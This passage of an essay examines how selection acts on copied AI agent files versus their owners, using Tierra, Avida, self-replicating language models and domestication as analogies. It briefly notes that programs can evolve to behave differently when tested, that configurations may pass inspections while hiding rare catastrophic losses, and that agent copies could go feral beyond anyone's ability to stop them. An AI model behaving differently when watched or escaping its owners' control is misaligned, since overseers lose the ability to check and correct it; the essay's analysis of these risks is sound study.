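Imperfect copying can stop those slower advantages from spreading at all. Let f be the chance that a successor adopts the strategy. A strategy with a 10% advantage spreads from a low starting point only if 1.1 × f is greater than 1, which requires f above about 91%. If f is 90%, the strategy disappears. If f is 95%, it spreads but stops at a share of 45%, where the successors who fail to learn it offset its faster growth. Exact copying removes this threshold, so even a tiny advantage in the files can spread in a large population.

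Human strategies can also pass between competitors, not just from an owner to a successor. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, notes that institutional knowledge moves between organisations as well as across generations. A shopkeeper can copy a competitor's prices the same afternoon, so the figure of 2,900 years applies only to strategies that stay in the family. Rival owners can also copy one another's agent files.

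Harré's main contribution is a version of the Price equation for firms that employ both people and AI agents. It splits the change in average performance into selection between firms, selection among the people in each firm, selection among its agents, and interactions between people and agents. For Anna's firm, the term for people is zero as long as she is the only person in it, and the term for agents is zero as long as all 43 run identical files. Only the difference between her firm and others remains, and it can't separate her effect from that of her files.

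The equation as Harré writes it has no term for what copying loses, so a clerk's half-remembered lesson and a saved rule would count the same. Using the equation to compare the two channels would require a separate loss term for people and for agents. The term would be close to zero for files, but the founder-death studies suggest it would often be large and negative for owners.

### Exact copying can preserve the owner's goals too

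Higher fidelity seems to favour the view that selection shifts to the agents, since files keep their advantages and owners lose theirs. But a file also preserves whatever its owner put into it. Clara, whose agents may not buy shares in arms makers, could leave her firm to a son who doesn't share her scruples. He might drop the rule within a week if he ran the firm himself, but if he leaves her files alone, every new account starts with it, and her wish outlives her more reliably than any habit she taught him. *AGI and Lock-in* discusses this possibility on a much larger scale. The goals it predicts will last for millions of years could be those of the people who set up the institution.

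Accurate copying alone therefore doesn't settle whether selection acts on agents or their owners. It preserves whatever is in the files, whether a trading rule that an agent discovered or a moral rule that an owner chose, but it doesn't make either one common. Clara's rule slows her growth, so it could survive unchanged in every one of her accounts while her share of the market shrank.

Clara's rule depends on her while she is alive, even though the swap test counts it as part of the configuration, which seems to support the view that selection acts on the agents. If she changed her mind about arms makers, she would edit the file, and an observer who knew her views could predict the edit. After her death, the file no longer follows anyone's opinion unless an heir or trustee takes over revising it. Her influence on what spreads is then a decision she made once, and its effects depend on how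 well she wrote it down.

Patel raises a related problem in a footnote. He expects AI to remove conflicts of interest inside a firm, because every manager would be a copy with the same aims. But he expects a worse conflict between those managers, who would know everything about the business, and the shareholders, who would know as little as they do now. An obedient agent has no conflict of interest with its owner, but it still knows more than the owner does. Clara's rule covers arms makers but doesn't mention a company that makes parts for both weather satellites and missiles. Copies with identical files and the same model will tend to treat such a company the same way in every account, and after her death nobody can ask her whether she would have done the same.

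## Experiments with self-copying programs

Exact copying preserves whatever an owner or an agent has written to a file, but it creates no new variation for selection to act on. Since around 1990, researchers have studied this trade-off in populations of short programs that copy themselves. Most of these programs have no owner, so the experiments show what selection does to copied code when nobody decides which copies to keep. In some experiments, researchers reward programs for useful work, which is closer to the situation in Anna's firm.

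### Tierra

Tierra is a simulated computer that the biologist Thomas Ray designed so that programs could evolve in it. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, compares its memory to territory and its processor time to energy. The memory can hold 60,000 instructions, each a simple command such as "add one to this number". Each program has its own block of memory, which other programs can read and run but can't overwrite. The processor runs each program in turn for a short time.

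Since multiplying programs would soon fill the memory, Ray added a routine called the reaper. Once the memory is 80% full, the reaper removes the program at the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and a program moves up when one of its instructions fails, so the reaper usually removes old programs first and faulty ones sooner. Ray also added random errors. The system flips one bit, a single 0 or 1, for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy, and another bit somewhere in memory for every 10,000 instructions they execute.

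Ray started each run with one program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. It found the labels at its beginning and end, and subtracted one address from the other to get its length. It then claimed a free stretch of memory of that length, copied itself there one instruction at a time, and released the copy as a separate program. The first copy took 839 steps. After about 400,000 steps the memory held roughly 375 programs, and the reaper began removing programs.

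### Parasites and resistant hosts

A change to a single bit could make this ancestor produce a parasite. If a particular bit flipped in one instruction of the label marking the start of the copying routine, that label became identical to the one marking the program's end. The altered program then calculated its length as 45 instructions and copied only those, leaving out the copying routine.

The 45-instruction offspring could not reproduce alone, but it could search nearby memory, find a copying routine in an 80-instruction neighbour and run it. These parasites descended from the programs they exploited. They did their hosts no direct harm, but they had less to copy, so they multiplied faster and competed for the same space. When hosts became scarce, many parasites were too far from a copying routine, their searches failed, and the reaper removed them. The two populations rose and fell in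 cycles, like those of predators and prey.

Host programs of 79 instructions then became common. At least some of them resisted the 45-instruction parasite, which soon died out among them. One 51-instruction parasite could live with these hosts, but 14 others of the same length could not. Hyper-parasites appeared later. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the hyper-parasite's code took over the parasite's processor and used it to copy the hyper-parasite from then on. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct. The shortest program to appear in Tierra had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's *Messenger*.

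Nothing in Ray's rules mentioned parasites or rewarded them. He contrasts Tierra with genetic algorithms, which alter candidate solutions, score them by a fixed rule and copy the best. In Tierra each program copies itself, so what helps it depends largely on the programs around it. Agents could come to depend on one another in a similar way. If Boris deleted the research tools from his files and had his agents read the market reports that Anna's agents publish, his agents would be cheaper to run, but they would fail if she stopped publishing.

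Ray still controlled how much processor time a program received for its length. When he favoured short programs, small parasites multiplied. When he favoured long ones, programs grew, in one run to more than 23,000 instructions. So even in Tierra, a person influenced which programs spread, without choosing any particular one.

### Avida

Programs in Avida, a later system, also copy themselves with errors, but experimenters can give extra processor time to programs that carry out computations the experimenters have chosen. Müller and colleagues cite both systems as evolution without a breeder, but that description fits Avida less well when experimenters do this.

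*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) reports the best-known experiment with self-copying programs. Each population had 3,600 programs on a grid, and each new program replaced its parent or one of the parent's neighbours. Programs could read in 32-bit strings and write one out. A program that wrote out the correct answer to one of nine logic functions ran 2 to 32 times faster, depending on how hard the function was.

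The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings and writes a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's language has only one logic instruction, and EQU needs at least five coordinated uses of it. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions. The ancestor could copy itself but perform none of the nine functions, and no single mutation could give it even the simplest one.

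| Functions that earned extra processor time | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All but one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed to reach EQU even though they produced more programs, an average of 21.5 million different ones each, against 12.2 million when all nine functions earned a reward. Rewards for simpler functions preserved pieces of code that later became parts of EQU. No particular piece was essential, since some populations reached EQU whichever rewards the researchers removed.

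In one population that the researchers traced step by step, EQU first appeared with the 111th change in the line of descent. The previous change had broken a simpler function and cut the program's rate of reproduction by more than half. When the researchers reversed that change in the first program that could perform EQU, the program lost the ability.

Anna rewards only profit, so if a trading strategy needs five rules that earn nothing separately, random changes to her files would rarely produce it. Similarly, random changes in Avida never produced EQU without intermediate rewards. Anna could try to reward intermediate steps, for example by keeping agents that forecast prices accurately, even before their forecasts make money. A person or a language model could also write all five rules at once, which no mutation in Avida could do.

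### Selection for copying and selection for work

Tierra and Avida help to distinguish selection for copying from selection for work. Selection for copying favours whatever lets a program be copied faster, more accurately or with fewer resources, even if the program does nothing else. Selection for work favours programs that do tasks their environment rewards with the resources to make more copies.

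In Lenski and colleagues' experiment, 13 of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU made the program less efficient at copying itself, and 20 would have been harmful overall if EQU had earned no reward. These mutations spread because the reward outweighed the harm. When only EQU earned a reward, no population evolved it, and the programs tended to become shorter and reproduce faster.

Selection among Anna's agents mostly favors those that do their work well, because profits pay for new accounts. But if server time became expensive and each account earned only a little, files that made an agent cheaper to run would spread even if they made it a slightly worse trader. The arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues was a similar case, because agents paid for every word and earned as much for a wrong answer as for a right one.

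Selecting programs for the work they do gives an owner more influence, since someone has to decide which work to reward. But Lenski and colleagues set the same rewards for 50 populations of self-copying programs, and 23 of them evolved the logic function EQU. Because the rewards were the same, the difference came from the programs and the chance changes in them. Rewards also work only if the programs do the same work when unobserved, and programs can evolve to behave differently when tested.

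### How many errors a lineage can survive

Copying errors supply new variants, but a lineage with too many errors loses what it has already gained. The chemist Manfred Eigen derived a limit in 1971, which biologists call the error threshold. Suppose the best sequence in a population has L symbols, and each symbol has a probability q of correct copying. The chance of a perfect copy is then q multiplied by itself L times, or q^L. If the best sequence reproduces σ times as fast as the average of the rest, it stays in the population only if:

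σ × q^L > 1

Solving for L gives the greatest length that selection can maintain:

L_max = ln σ / −ln q ≈ ln σ / (1 − q)

The approximation holds when errors are rare. The condition has the same form as for a strategy passed from parents to children, except that a faithful copy becomes less likely as the sequence gets longer.

If the best program reproduces twice as fast as the rest, Tierra's error rates of one per 1,000 to one per 2,500 copied instructions limit program length to about 690 to 1,730 instructions. Ray reports that two of his communities died out soon after the dominant programs grew from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400, while the error rate stayed the same. He suggests that the programs may have "melted". This is consistent with the estimated limit, although the twofold advantage is a guess and the formula leaves out errors that occur after copying.

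Past the threshold, the best sequence disappears and the population drifts among the possible sequences, as *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* describes. But the threshold depends on what is assumed about the other sequences. According to *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, most studies unrealistically assume one best sequence and many equally poor ones, none of them lethal. Harmless errors also raise the maximum sequence length. By the formula in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*, it roughly doubles if half of all errors make no difference.

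Anna's identity files have about 50,000 characters. Her accounts multiply by 1.2 a quarter and Boris's by 1.05, so her advantage σ is about 1.14 per round of copying. If a language model had to retype the files for each new account, the advantage would survive only if harmful mistakes were rarer than about one in 375,000 characters, or one in every seven or eight copies. A computer copies files with so few mistakes that this limit does not matter, so Anna can add as many rules as she likes without endangering the old ones.

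### Survival of the flattest

When copying errors are frequent, the fastest copier can lose to a slower one that tolerates errors better. Suppose program A makes two copies in the time program B makes 1.5. If errors ruin 40% of A's copies and 10% of B's, A leaves 1.2 working copies and B leaves 1.35.

Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, evolved 40 pairs of populations of self-copying programs. The two populations in each pair came from the same ancestor, but one had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the main program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the one from the high-mutation population. When the two programs in each of these 12 pairs competed at a range of mutation rates, the slower one always won once the rate was high enough.

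They call the result "survival of the flattest". Caltech explains the name by picturing fitness as a landscape where height is speed of reproduction. The fast programs occupy a high, narrow peak, where a small step in any direction leads to a long fall, while the slow ones occupy a lower, broader peak, where most small changes make little difference. So if several people edit Anna's files, rules that earn a little less but still work after a careless edit could outlast rules that must be exactly right.

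High error rates also make the unit of selection harder to identify. According to *Viral quasispecies*, Eigen's theory introduced the idea that selection acts on a whole group of related mutants. The group grows together, and its average success matters more than that of its best member. If each of the 43 agents at Anna's firm wrote its own notes, and each new account copied the folder of any one of them, the nearest equivalent to this group would be the lineage. Selection would still act on configurations, but no exact set of files would stay common for long.

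### Why error rates fall too low

Too many copying errors are harmful, but improvement requires some, so an intermediate rate should be best. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (2008), Clune, Misevic and colleagues looked for that rate in Avida. They ran 50 populations at each of 15 fixed rates, from one mutation per 100,000 copies to ten per copy. After roughly 15,000 generations, the populations with about 4.6 mutations per copy had adapted best.

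The researchers then let the mutation rate evolve, starting some populations above the best rate and others below it. In both cases the rate settled far below the best value, and the populations adapted much less than those with the rate fixed at 4.6. The rate passed through the best value on its way down in the populations that started high.

Clune and colleagues had programs with the best long-term mutation rate compete against otherwise identical programs that never mutated. The non-mutating programs drove the others extinct in all 50 runs, in fewer than 40 generations. Harmful mutations reduce a program's offspring immediately, but the benefit of a rare good mutation comes later, and the lineage that could have produced it may be extinct by then.

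In a simplified version of Avida, the mutation rate evolved close to its best value when each small step towards a better program was itself an improvement. When programs had to pass through several worse versions first, the rate fell far too low, and it fell further when there were more of these versions to pass through.

Owners face a similar choice between freezing their files and experimenting with them. Most random changes to profitable files make them worse, so a firm that freezes its files will often grow faster for a while than one that keeps experimenting. But when the market changes, the frozen firm has no other versions to switch to. Anna can limit the harm from a bad change by trying it in one account before copying it to the other 42. A program in Avida passes each mutation straight to its offspring, so Clune and colleagues' result probably overstates the pressure on a careful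 owner to stop experimenting.

### Language models that rebuild themselves

The programs in Tierra and Avida are tiny, and none contains a language model. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, made language models the replicators. Most of his experiments used very small models because each generation had to train new ones from scratch.

The first model had about 1.2 million parameters and a "genome" of 1,791 characters. The genome is a program that builds a new language model and trains it on the genome's own text. The new model learns to recite the genome, the computer runs the recited version, and the cycle repeats. A language model picks each character by chance from a range of likely ones, so it sometimes makes mistakes, which are the mutations.

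Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and took 20 offspring from each model. Of each 20, 14 were exact copies in the first generation, 15 in the second and 14 in the third. Every mutation in the rest was fatal, because nearly any change to such a short program breaks it. When he added lines that the computer ignores, some mutations were harmless, and offspring inherited them.

One experiment tested whether selection could improve copying, starting with a model designed to copy itself poorly. It made exact copies only about 5.5% of the time. A population of 100 such models competed, each with a fixed budget of computation to spend on training and on offspring. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations accounted for the rise, each disabling a pair of settings that had made the models learn badly. The population nearly died out, with only 7 to 12 of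 the 100 models working in the first few generations. This was a single population, so the 92% figure would probably differ in another run.

In another population, Hintze first chose parents by how few resources they used for training. A mutant that barely trained its model soon took 99 of the 100 places, but its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

Parts of the genome that did not affect success decayed. One lineage carried 100 facts, such as the capital of France. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines had changed and the model answered 84 of the questions correctly. A story that another lineage carried shrank from 2,141 characters to 1,282, so every later copy took fewer resources. If agents reproduced like this, mistakes would slowly garble Clara's rule against arms makers, and selection would favour the garbled copies that ignored it. Exact copying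 prevents the mistakes but does not stop selection from favouring agents that ignore the rule.

Hintze also tried models that made small random changes to their own weights as they copied them. He started 100 populations at each of four mutation rates and gave them a simple game in which the models had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. None of the populations came close to mastering it, and at the highest rate most died out. In 12 populations, however, the models stopped mutating because two stray characters had turned the line of code that made the changes into a comment, which the computer ignores. Their offspring were perfect copies from then on, and the lineages survived but could no longer improve.

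A model that copies its weight file without changes can replicate but cannot evolve. Hintze tried giving every exact copy a fitness of zero, but all 80 populations died out.

One design did combine accurate copying with improvement. In Hintze's lineage, the model learned to vary a block of 64 letters that controlled its play in the same game, while copying the rest of its genome with few errors. About four letters changed per offspring, and after 107 steps the lineage played perfectly. The rest of the genome was not fully protected, however. At step 97 the code that produced the variation mutated and could no longer write three of the twelve letters. An OpenClaw agent already has a similar structure, since its notes change from day to day while its program and model stay the same.

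### Sorting and continued evolution

Selection can still act when copying is exact, but it can only sort existing variants, making some common and eliminating others. Continued evolution also needs new variants, some of them better than any that existed before.

Ray's experiments include a clear case of sorting. To study how programs competed, he set the mutation rate to zero and started with 20 kinds of self-copying program, each of a different length. After 30 million steps, only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the experiment with one kind of parasite added, 16 kinds remained, including the parasite. Sorting therefore doesn't always leave only one variant, because variants can affect one another in ways that let several survive.

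Anna's share of the accounts also grows by sorting between two sets of files that never change, so the average growth rate can't rise above her 20%.

A large market can still find a fast-growing configuration by sorting alone. Suppose the growth rates of newly written configurations follow a bell curve, with an average of 10% a quarter and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The best of ten would typically grow at about 16%, and the best of a thousand at about 23%. But if a lineage began with the best of ten and its growth rate rose by one point a year from new changes, it would match the growth rate of the best of a thousand in about seven years and then exceed it.

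New variation reaches agents by several routes.

| Source of variation | What changes | Who or what supplies it | Where the change appears first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to the files | Rules, persona, standing mandate | The owner, an employee or the agent itself | Wherever someone saves the new version |
| Memory | Notes on facts, decisions and mistakes | The agent's own experience | One account, then any copies of its folder |
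| Installed skills | Written procedures from another lineage | Another owner or a public library | The accounts that install them |
| Model updates | The weights behind every response | The model company | Every account that uses the model |

Tierra's equivalent of the installed skills was the code that parasites moved between programs. This kept the programs changing even with mutation switched off. Ray had to add a rule that every program must breed true before he could study competition alone.

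Model updates differ from the other sources because they can change all the competitors at once. If Anna and Boris use the same model and its developer replaces it, both firms change on the same day, but the difference between them may stay the same. An update creates a difference for selection to act on only if the two sets of files respond differently to it, or if one firm switches earlier. Mostly it resembles a change of climate, which affects every animal in a region and favours those that happen to suit it.

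Sorting alone can't show whether an improvement came from Anna's judgement or her agents' notes, because in both cases a better file appears and becomes common.

### What does not carry over

The biggest difference between these experiments and a trading firm is that the firm makes most changes to its agents deliberately, whereas mutations in Tierra and Avida are random. A good editor needs to try far fewer versions than the millions of programs that each population in Lenski and colleagues' experiments went through.

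Text written for a language model is also less fragile than program code. Ray avoided ordinary machine code partly because almost any random change to it produces a program that doesn't work, and nearly every mutation in Hintze's first genome was fatal for the same reason. A language model will usually still understand a trading rule with a misspelt word. Plain-text files are therefore on something like the broad peak in survival of the flattest, although a missing "not" can still ruin a trading account.

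Generations also pass quickly in the experiments. The populations in Lenski and colleagues' study ran for almost 16,000 generations of the ancestor. If Anna opens new accounts once a quarter, the same number would take about 4,000 years. A script that copied the best files every hour would take under two years, but only if an hour's trading were enough to show which files were best.

Capable language models are much harder to rebuild than Hintze's small ones. He had Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, train a copy from its own output. After two billion tokens, about two days' work for a data-centre chip, the copy had recovered only about a third of the parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. The smallest model that could write a working self-replicating genome was 45 times larger than Qwen3-0.6B. Owners of agents don't need to rebuild the model, because they don't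 copy the weights.

Ray described his programs as capable of open-ended evolution, meaning they could keep producing new kinds of program indefinitely. But in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, an overview of the field, Stepney (2025) lists open-ended adaptation among the requirements for life and concludes that nobody has yet shown a virtual system that meets them all. New parasites and defences are therefore good evidence that copied code can evolve in unplanned directions, but weak evidence that it would do so without limit.

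No program in Tierra had an owner who could delete it for being a parasite. Ray could have stopped a run, but he wanted to see what would happen. Anna has a stake in the result, and she can check her accounts at the end of any quarter and remove any agent she doesn't like.

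## What domesticated plants and animals show

Farmers have been removing the plants and animals they don't like for about 10,000 years, much as Anna can remove an agent at the end of a quarter. Domestication is the longest record of what happens when people decide what breeds. Boudry and Friederich use this record to argue that bred AI need not become selfish. It also bears on whether selection acts on the domesticated plants and animals or on the people who keep them.

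### Selection without a plan

In *The Origin of Species*, Darwin shows how exact deliberate selection, which he called methodical selection, could be. Sir John Sebright, a pigeon breeder, used to say that he could produce any given feather in three years but needed six for the head and beak. In Saxony, where selecting merino sheep was a trade, graders put each sheep on a table and studied it three times, months apart, before choosing the very best for breeding.

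In unconscious selection, breeders aren't trying to change the breed. Someone who keeps pointers wants good dogs and breeds from the best ones. Selection of this kind can happen even where nobody thinks about inheritance. For example, people in a famine save their most useful animals, which then leave more offspring than the rest.

Darwin's best example is two flocks of Leicester sheep. Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess each started with sheep from the breeder Robert Bakewell, and for more than fifty years neither brought in sheep from any other stock. By then the flocks looked like quite different varieties, which neither man had expected or wanted.

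Anna's mandate to open accounts from profits is closer to unconscious than to methodical selection. She wants profit each quarter and has no plan for what her agents should be like in ten years. If two owners started with the same folder and each kept copying whichever of their own accounts earned the most, their files could diverge as the two flocks did.

Darwin also noticed that domestic breeds differ greatly on the outside and much less in their internal organs, because breeders can hardly select what they can't see. Anna sees account balances, but the way an agent reaches its decisions is more like an internal organ, and it can change a good deal before she has any reason to look.

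### Crops that cannot sow themselves

The ears of wild wheat and barley break apart when ripe, and the grain grows where it falls. Some mutant plants keep their grain on the ear. In the wild that is a severe handicap, but a harvester who cuts the ears and carries them home collects more grain from the mutants. If the harvester sows part of the crop next year, the mutants become more common, even if no one has noticed them.

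Plants that hold their grain could in principle take over a field quickly. Suppose a harvest brings in 90% of the grain from plants that hold it and 60% from plants that scatter it, and all of next year's seed comes from the harvest. The ratio of holding to scattering plants then rises by a factor of 1.5 a year, which takes the holding type from one plant in a million to half the field in 34 years. Excavated grain from the Near East suggests that the change took more than a thousand years, which would put the average advantage below 1.4% a year. Early farmers probably weakened the effect by cutting grain before it was ripe, gathering it from the ground, or topping up their seed from wild stands.

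Modern wheat depends on people to thresh and sow it, though nobody planned this. Selection changed the plants. Farmers set the direction of selection by using sickles, but one farmer's sickle had much the same effect as another's, so differences between farmers explain little of the result.

### Foxes bred for tameness

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began testing whether selection for tameness alone could produce a domestic animal. He started with 30 male and 100 female foxes from fur farms, and his team judged each animal by its reaction to a hand in its cage. They bred from roughly the calmest 10% of each generation, according to Undark's *The Fox in the Time Machine* (2019), and within six generations had foxes that wagged their tails and begged for belly rubs. Lyudmila Trut, who has worked on the experiment from the start, says in Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be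 Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* that these "elite" foxes made up 2% of the sixth generation and about 70% by 2017. She and Belyaev also transplanted embryos between tame and aggressive mothers, and the pups behaved like their genetic mothers.

The keepers fed and housed a second, unselected line in the same way, so differences between keepers can't explain why one line became tame. The experiment resembles the half of the swap test that holds the owner fixed. It also gives the breeder view some support. After Belyaev died in 1985, Trut kept using his criterion. A test as simple as putting a hand in a cage is easy for a successor to learn, probably much easier than an investor's judgement.

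Some of the tame foxes had floppy ears, curled tails or white patches, which biologists group with other features as the "domestication syndrome". The experiment became famous for the stronger claim that selection for calmness alone had produced these features. If that were true, the foxes would be a striking example of correlated traits. Müller's group and Boudry disagree about whether ability and controllability in AI are correlated in this way.

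Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, argue that the evidence doesn't support that claim. The founders descended from foxes that breeders on Prince Edward Island in Canada had kept since the late 1800s and selected for looks and, to some extent, behaviour, so they were not wild. Some foxes there were already tame or had white patches decades before Belyaev began. Among the Russian foxes, white patches occurred in 12% of the selected line and 1% of the unselected line, curled tails in 9% and 1%, and ears that were slow to stand up in 0.23% and 0.17%. Nobody had shown that the tamer individuals within the selected line were more likely to have these features, and both lines were small enough for chance alone to produce large differences between them.

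A later study of skulls, *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, supports Lord and colleagues on one point. Wild foxes differed more from farmed foxes than the selected and unselected farm foxes differed from each other, though the samples were small. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a reply, accepts some of their account of the foxes' origins but calls their criteria for a domestication trait too restrictive. Trut, who also disputes the criticism, told Science News that fewer than 10% of the fur-farm foxes were not very fearful or aggressive.

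This changes the explanation for how quickly the foxes became tame, but it doesn't cast doubt on their tameness. Even Trut's figure allows for a calm minority to breed from. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, a genetic study of the foxes, concludes that the rapid response during the first ten generations came from variation already present in the founders. This is sorting, as when Anna's files become more common relative to Boris's. When Belyaev tried the same with wild river otters, few bred in captivity, and he gave up. The foxes are good evidence that a breeder can quickly make an existing trait common, but they are weak evidence about which other traits will come with it.

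### Weeds that pass inspection

Farmers unintentionally bred a form of barnyard grass, one of the worst weeds of rice fields, that looks like rice. Most barnyard grass sprawls along the ground and has red stems, but this form stands upright and has green stems. Chinese farmers planted and weeded by hand, and they pulled up the plants that stood out, which left the ones that looked like rice. Biologists call this Vavilovian mimicry, after the Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov. Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight* describes a study that sequenced the genomes of both forms and estimated that the rice-like form spread from the Yangtze basin about 1,000 years ago. Some weeds even became crops themselves, as rye and oats probably did.

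Farmers often mistook the mimic's seedlings for rice and transplanted them into the paddies, according to the *Revised Barnyardgrass Factsheet* (2025) from GROW, an American weed-control network. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, a first-hand account of the genome study, suggests that crop mimicry may be the only kind of mimicry that deceives humans.

Careful weeding can strengthen this selection. If one weeding removes 95% of the red, sprawling plants and 80% of those that look like rice, 5% of the first kind and 20% of the second survive, so the ratio of mimics to red plants rises fourfold in a season. A careless weeding that removes 50% and 40% raises it only 1.2-fold. The careful farmer has far fewer weeds, but a growing share of them look like rice.

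In the southern Mississippi valley, the main rice region of the United States, ordinary barnyard grass is a serious weed, but the form that mimics rice never became widespread. Kenneth Olsen, who worked on the study, suspects this is because American growers use machines rather than hand labour, so looking like rice brings less advantage. Herbicides select for resistance instead, and barnyard grass has evolved resistance to several of them.

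The mimic weakens the assumption that people get what they want when they choose what survives. Farmers decided which plants to pull, and the plants could not resist, yet the lineage that spread was one the farmers would have destroyed if they had recognised it. The farmers' wishes explain what a weed had to look like to survive, but this weed spread because of its own heritable differences.

Something similar could happen to Anna even if every agent obeyed her and reported truthfully. Suppose a clerk deletes any configuration whose monthly results look erratic. A configuration that makes small, steady gains but loses everything once in ten years would pass nearly every inspection, and its copies would replace those of a safer one whose monthly results vary more. The agents need not hide anything from the clerk for this to happen, just as barnyard grass does not intend to fool farmers.

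### Why abundant cattle are not rivals

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates the total mass of each major group of living things. It counts only carbon, so that organisms of different size and water content can be compared.

| Group | Billion tonnes of carbon |
|---|---|
| Livestock, mostly cattle and pigs | 0.1 |
| Humans | 0.06 |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 |
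| Domestic poultry | 0.005 |
| Wild birds | 0.002 |

Bar-On and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute of Science estimate that livestock outweigh wild mammals about 14 to 1. A later census from the same group puts the live weight of livestock at about 630 million tonnes, 30 times that of wild land mammals and 15 times that of wild marine mammals. Bar-On and colleagues also estimate that the total mass of mammals has risen about fourfold since before humans had much effect, while that of wild mammals has fallen to about a sixth. The figures for the distant past are very uncertain, according to *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*. That uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison between today's animals.

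Despite these numbers, nobody regards cattle as competitors of farmers. Farmers compete with one another for land, customers and loans, and a cow can get none of these except through a farmer. Farmers also decide each year how many calves to raise and how many animals to slaughter. The growth of herds has instead harmed the wild animals whose land farmers took for pasture and crops.

But bulls also compete with each other, and their owners matter much less in that competition. Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, a Holstein bull born in 1962, had about 16,000 daughters because farmers could buy his frozen semen and cows descended from him gave a lot of milk. His genes spread through herds whose owners had little in common beyond wanting more milk. Along with his other genes, he passed on a mutation that kills a calf before birth if the calf inherits it from both parents. Geneticists later estimated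 that the mutation had ended about half a million pregnancies, though the extra milk was worth far more than the loss.

Cattle show that selection can act on what people breed while the owners keep full control of it. Studying the bull Chief would have predicted the next generation of dairy cows better than studying the farmers who bought his semen. This supports the claim that Anna's files could become the unit of selection while she stays in charge of them.

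The comparison with domesticated animals is weaker in who controls the business. Cows don't decide when to buy a field or sell a crop, so however good they are, a farm still depends heavily on the farmer's judgement. Anna's agents do work that a farmer does in person, and this difference matters more than the number of agents.

### Whether wheat domesticated people

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Sapiens* that wheat domesticated humans. Ten thousand years ago wheat was a wild grass in a small part of the Middle East, and it now covers more than two million square kilometres. To grow it, people cleared stones, carried water and dung, and settled beside their fields, often working harder than foragers and eating a less varied diet. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that all cultivated crops contain about 10 billion tonnes of carbon, more than 150 times as much as all living people.

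The claim is reasonable as a description of whose life changed. Farming let populations grow far beyond what foraging could feed, so a large village could not go back to foraging even if its people wanted to. Any one family could switch from wheat to barley, but the village could not give up grain. This kind of dependence can arise without wheat intending anything and without any particular farmer losing control of his own field.

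Selection requires more than change, though. Wheat changed because plants that held their grain left more descendants. The changes in people were mostly habits learned from their parents and neighbours.

Dairying is a better example of selection on owners. Most people lose the ability to digest milk sugar after childhood, but in populations with a long history of dairying, genetic variants that preserve it became common over the past ten thousand years. Adults who could drink milk left more descendants, so keeping cattle affected which owners became common. Herders' children often inherited both the variant and the herd, which is close to the joint selection of owner and AI that Rainey describes. But people with the variant can digest milk from any cow, and a cow gives milk to anyone who feeds it, so herders and their cattle never became a single unit.

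### How far the likeness holds for obedient agents

Obedient agents resemble livestock in some respects but not others. The table compares Anna's agents with cattle, which farmers want, and the rice mimic, an unwanted plant.

| Point | Cattle | Rice mimic | Anna's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls reproduction | The farmer | Nobody, though farmers remove plants | Anna, through a mandate that the agents carry out |
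| Part in choosing | None | None | Can write the changes and compare the results |
| Time per generation | About five years | One season | A quarter, or much less |
| Recall | Slaughter or sale | Very hard, since seed stays in the soil | Deletion, for the copies Anna holds |
| Going feral | Herds that breed without a keeper | Was never under control | Copies that nobody is able to stop |

Darwin thought that control over mating did much to explain which animals have distinct breeds. Pigeons can pair for life, so a fancier can keep many breeds in one aviary, whereas cats roam at night and people rarely managed to keep a breed separate. Owners of AI agents can use passwords and access rights to control who copies their files. Animal owners are also limited because many species breed badly in captivity, and the first people who tried to farm foxes failed repeatedly. Files in a folder can be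 copied without this difficulty.

Domesticated plants and animals also differ from Anna's agents in what happens when the owner does nothing. If a wheat farmer does nothing, no one sows the next crop, and if Trut's staff had stopped pairing foxes, the tame line would have ended. Anna's agents have a standing mandate, so if she does nothing, they open more accounts and keep breeding unless she stops them.

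Breeders also have to wait for variation to appear. Darwin doubted that anyone had tried to make a fantail before seeing a pigeon with a slightly unusual tail. But Anna can ask an agent for a version that trades less in August, and it can write one that afternoon. She may even let an agent choose which version to keep. The breeder comparison is weakest here, because in domestication only the humans had foresight.

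Shorter generations make breeding more powerful and supervision harder. In a 45-year career, a cattle breeder sees about nine generations and a fox breeder 45. Anna would see 180 if she selected on quarterly accounts, or 2,340 if a script copied the best files every week. The Saxon graders had months between inspections of the same sheep. If each of Anna's 43 agents rewrites its notes every week and each folder takes half an hour to read, she needs more than 21 hours a week to read them all. She will probably look only at the profits, and her selection will change from methodical to unconscious.

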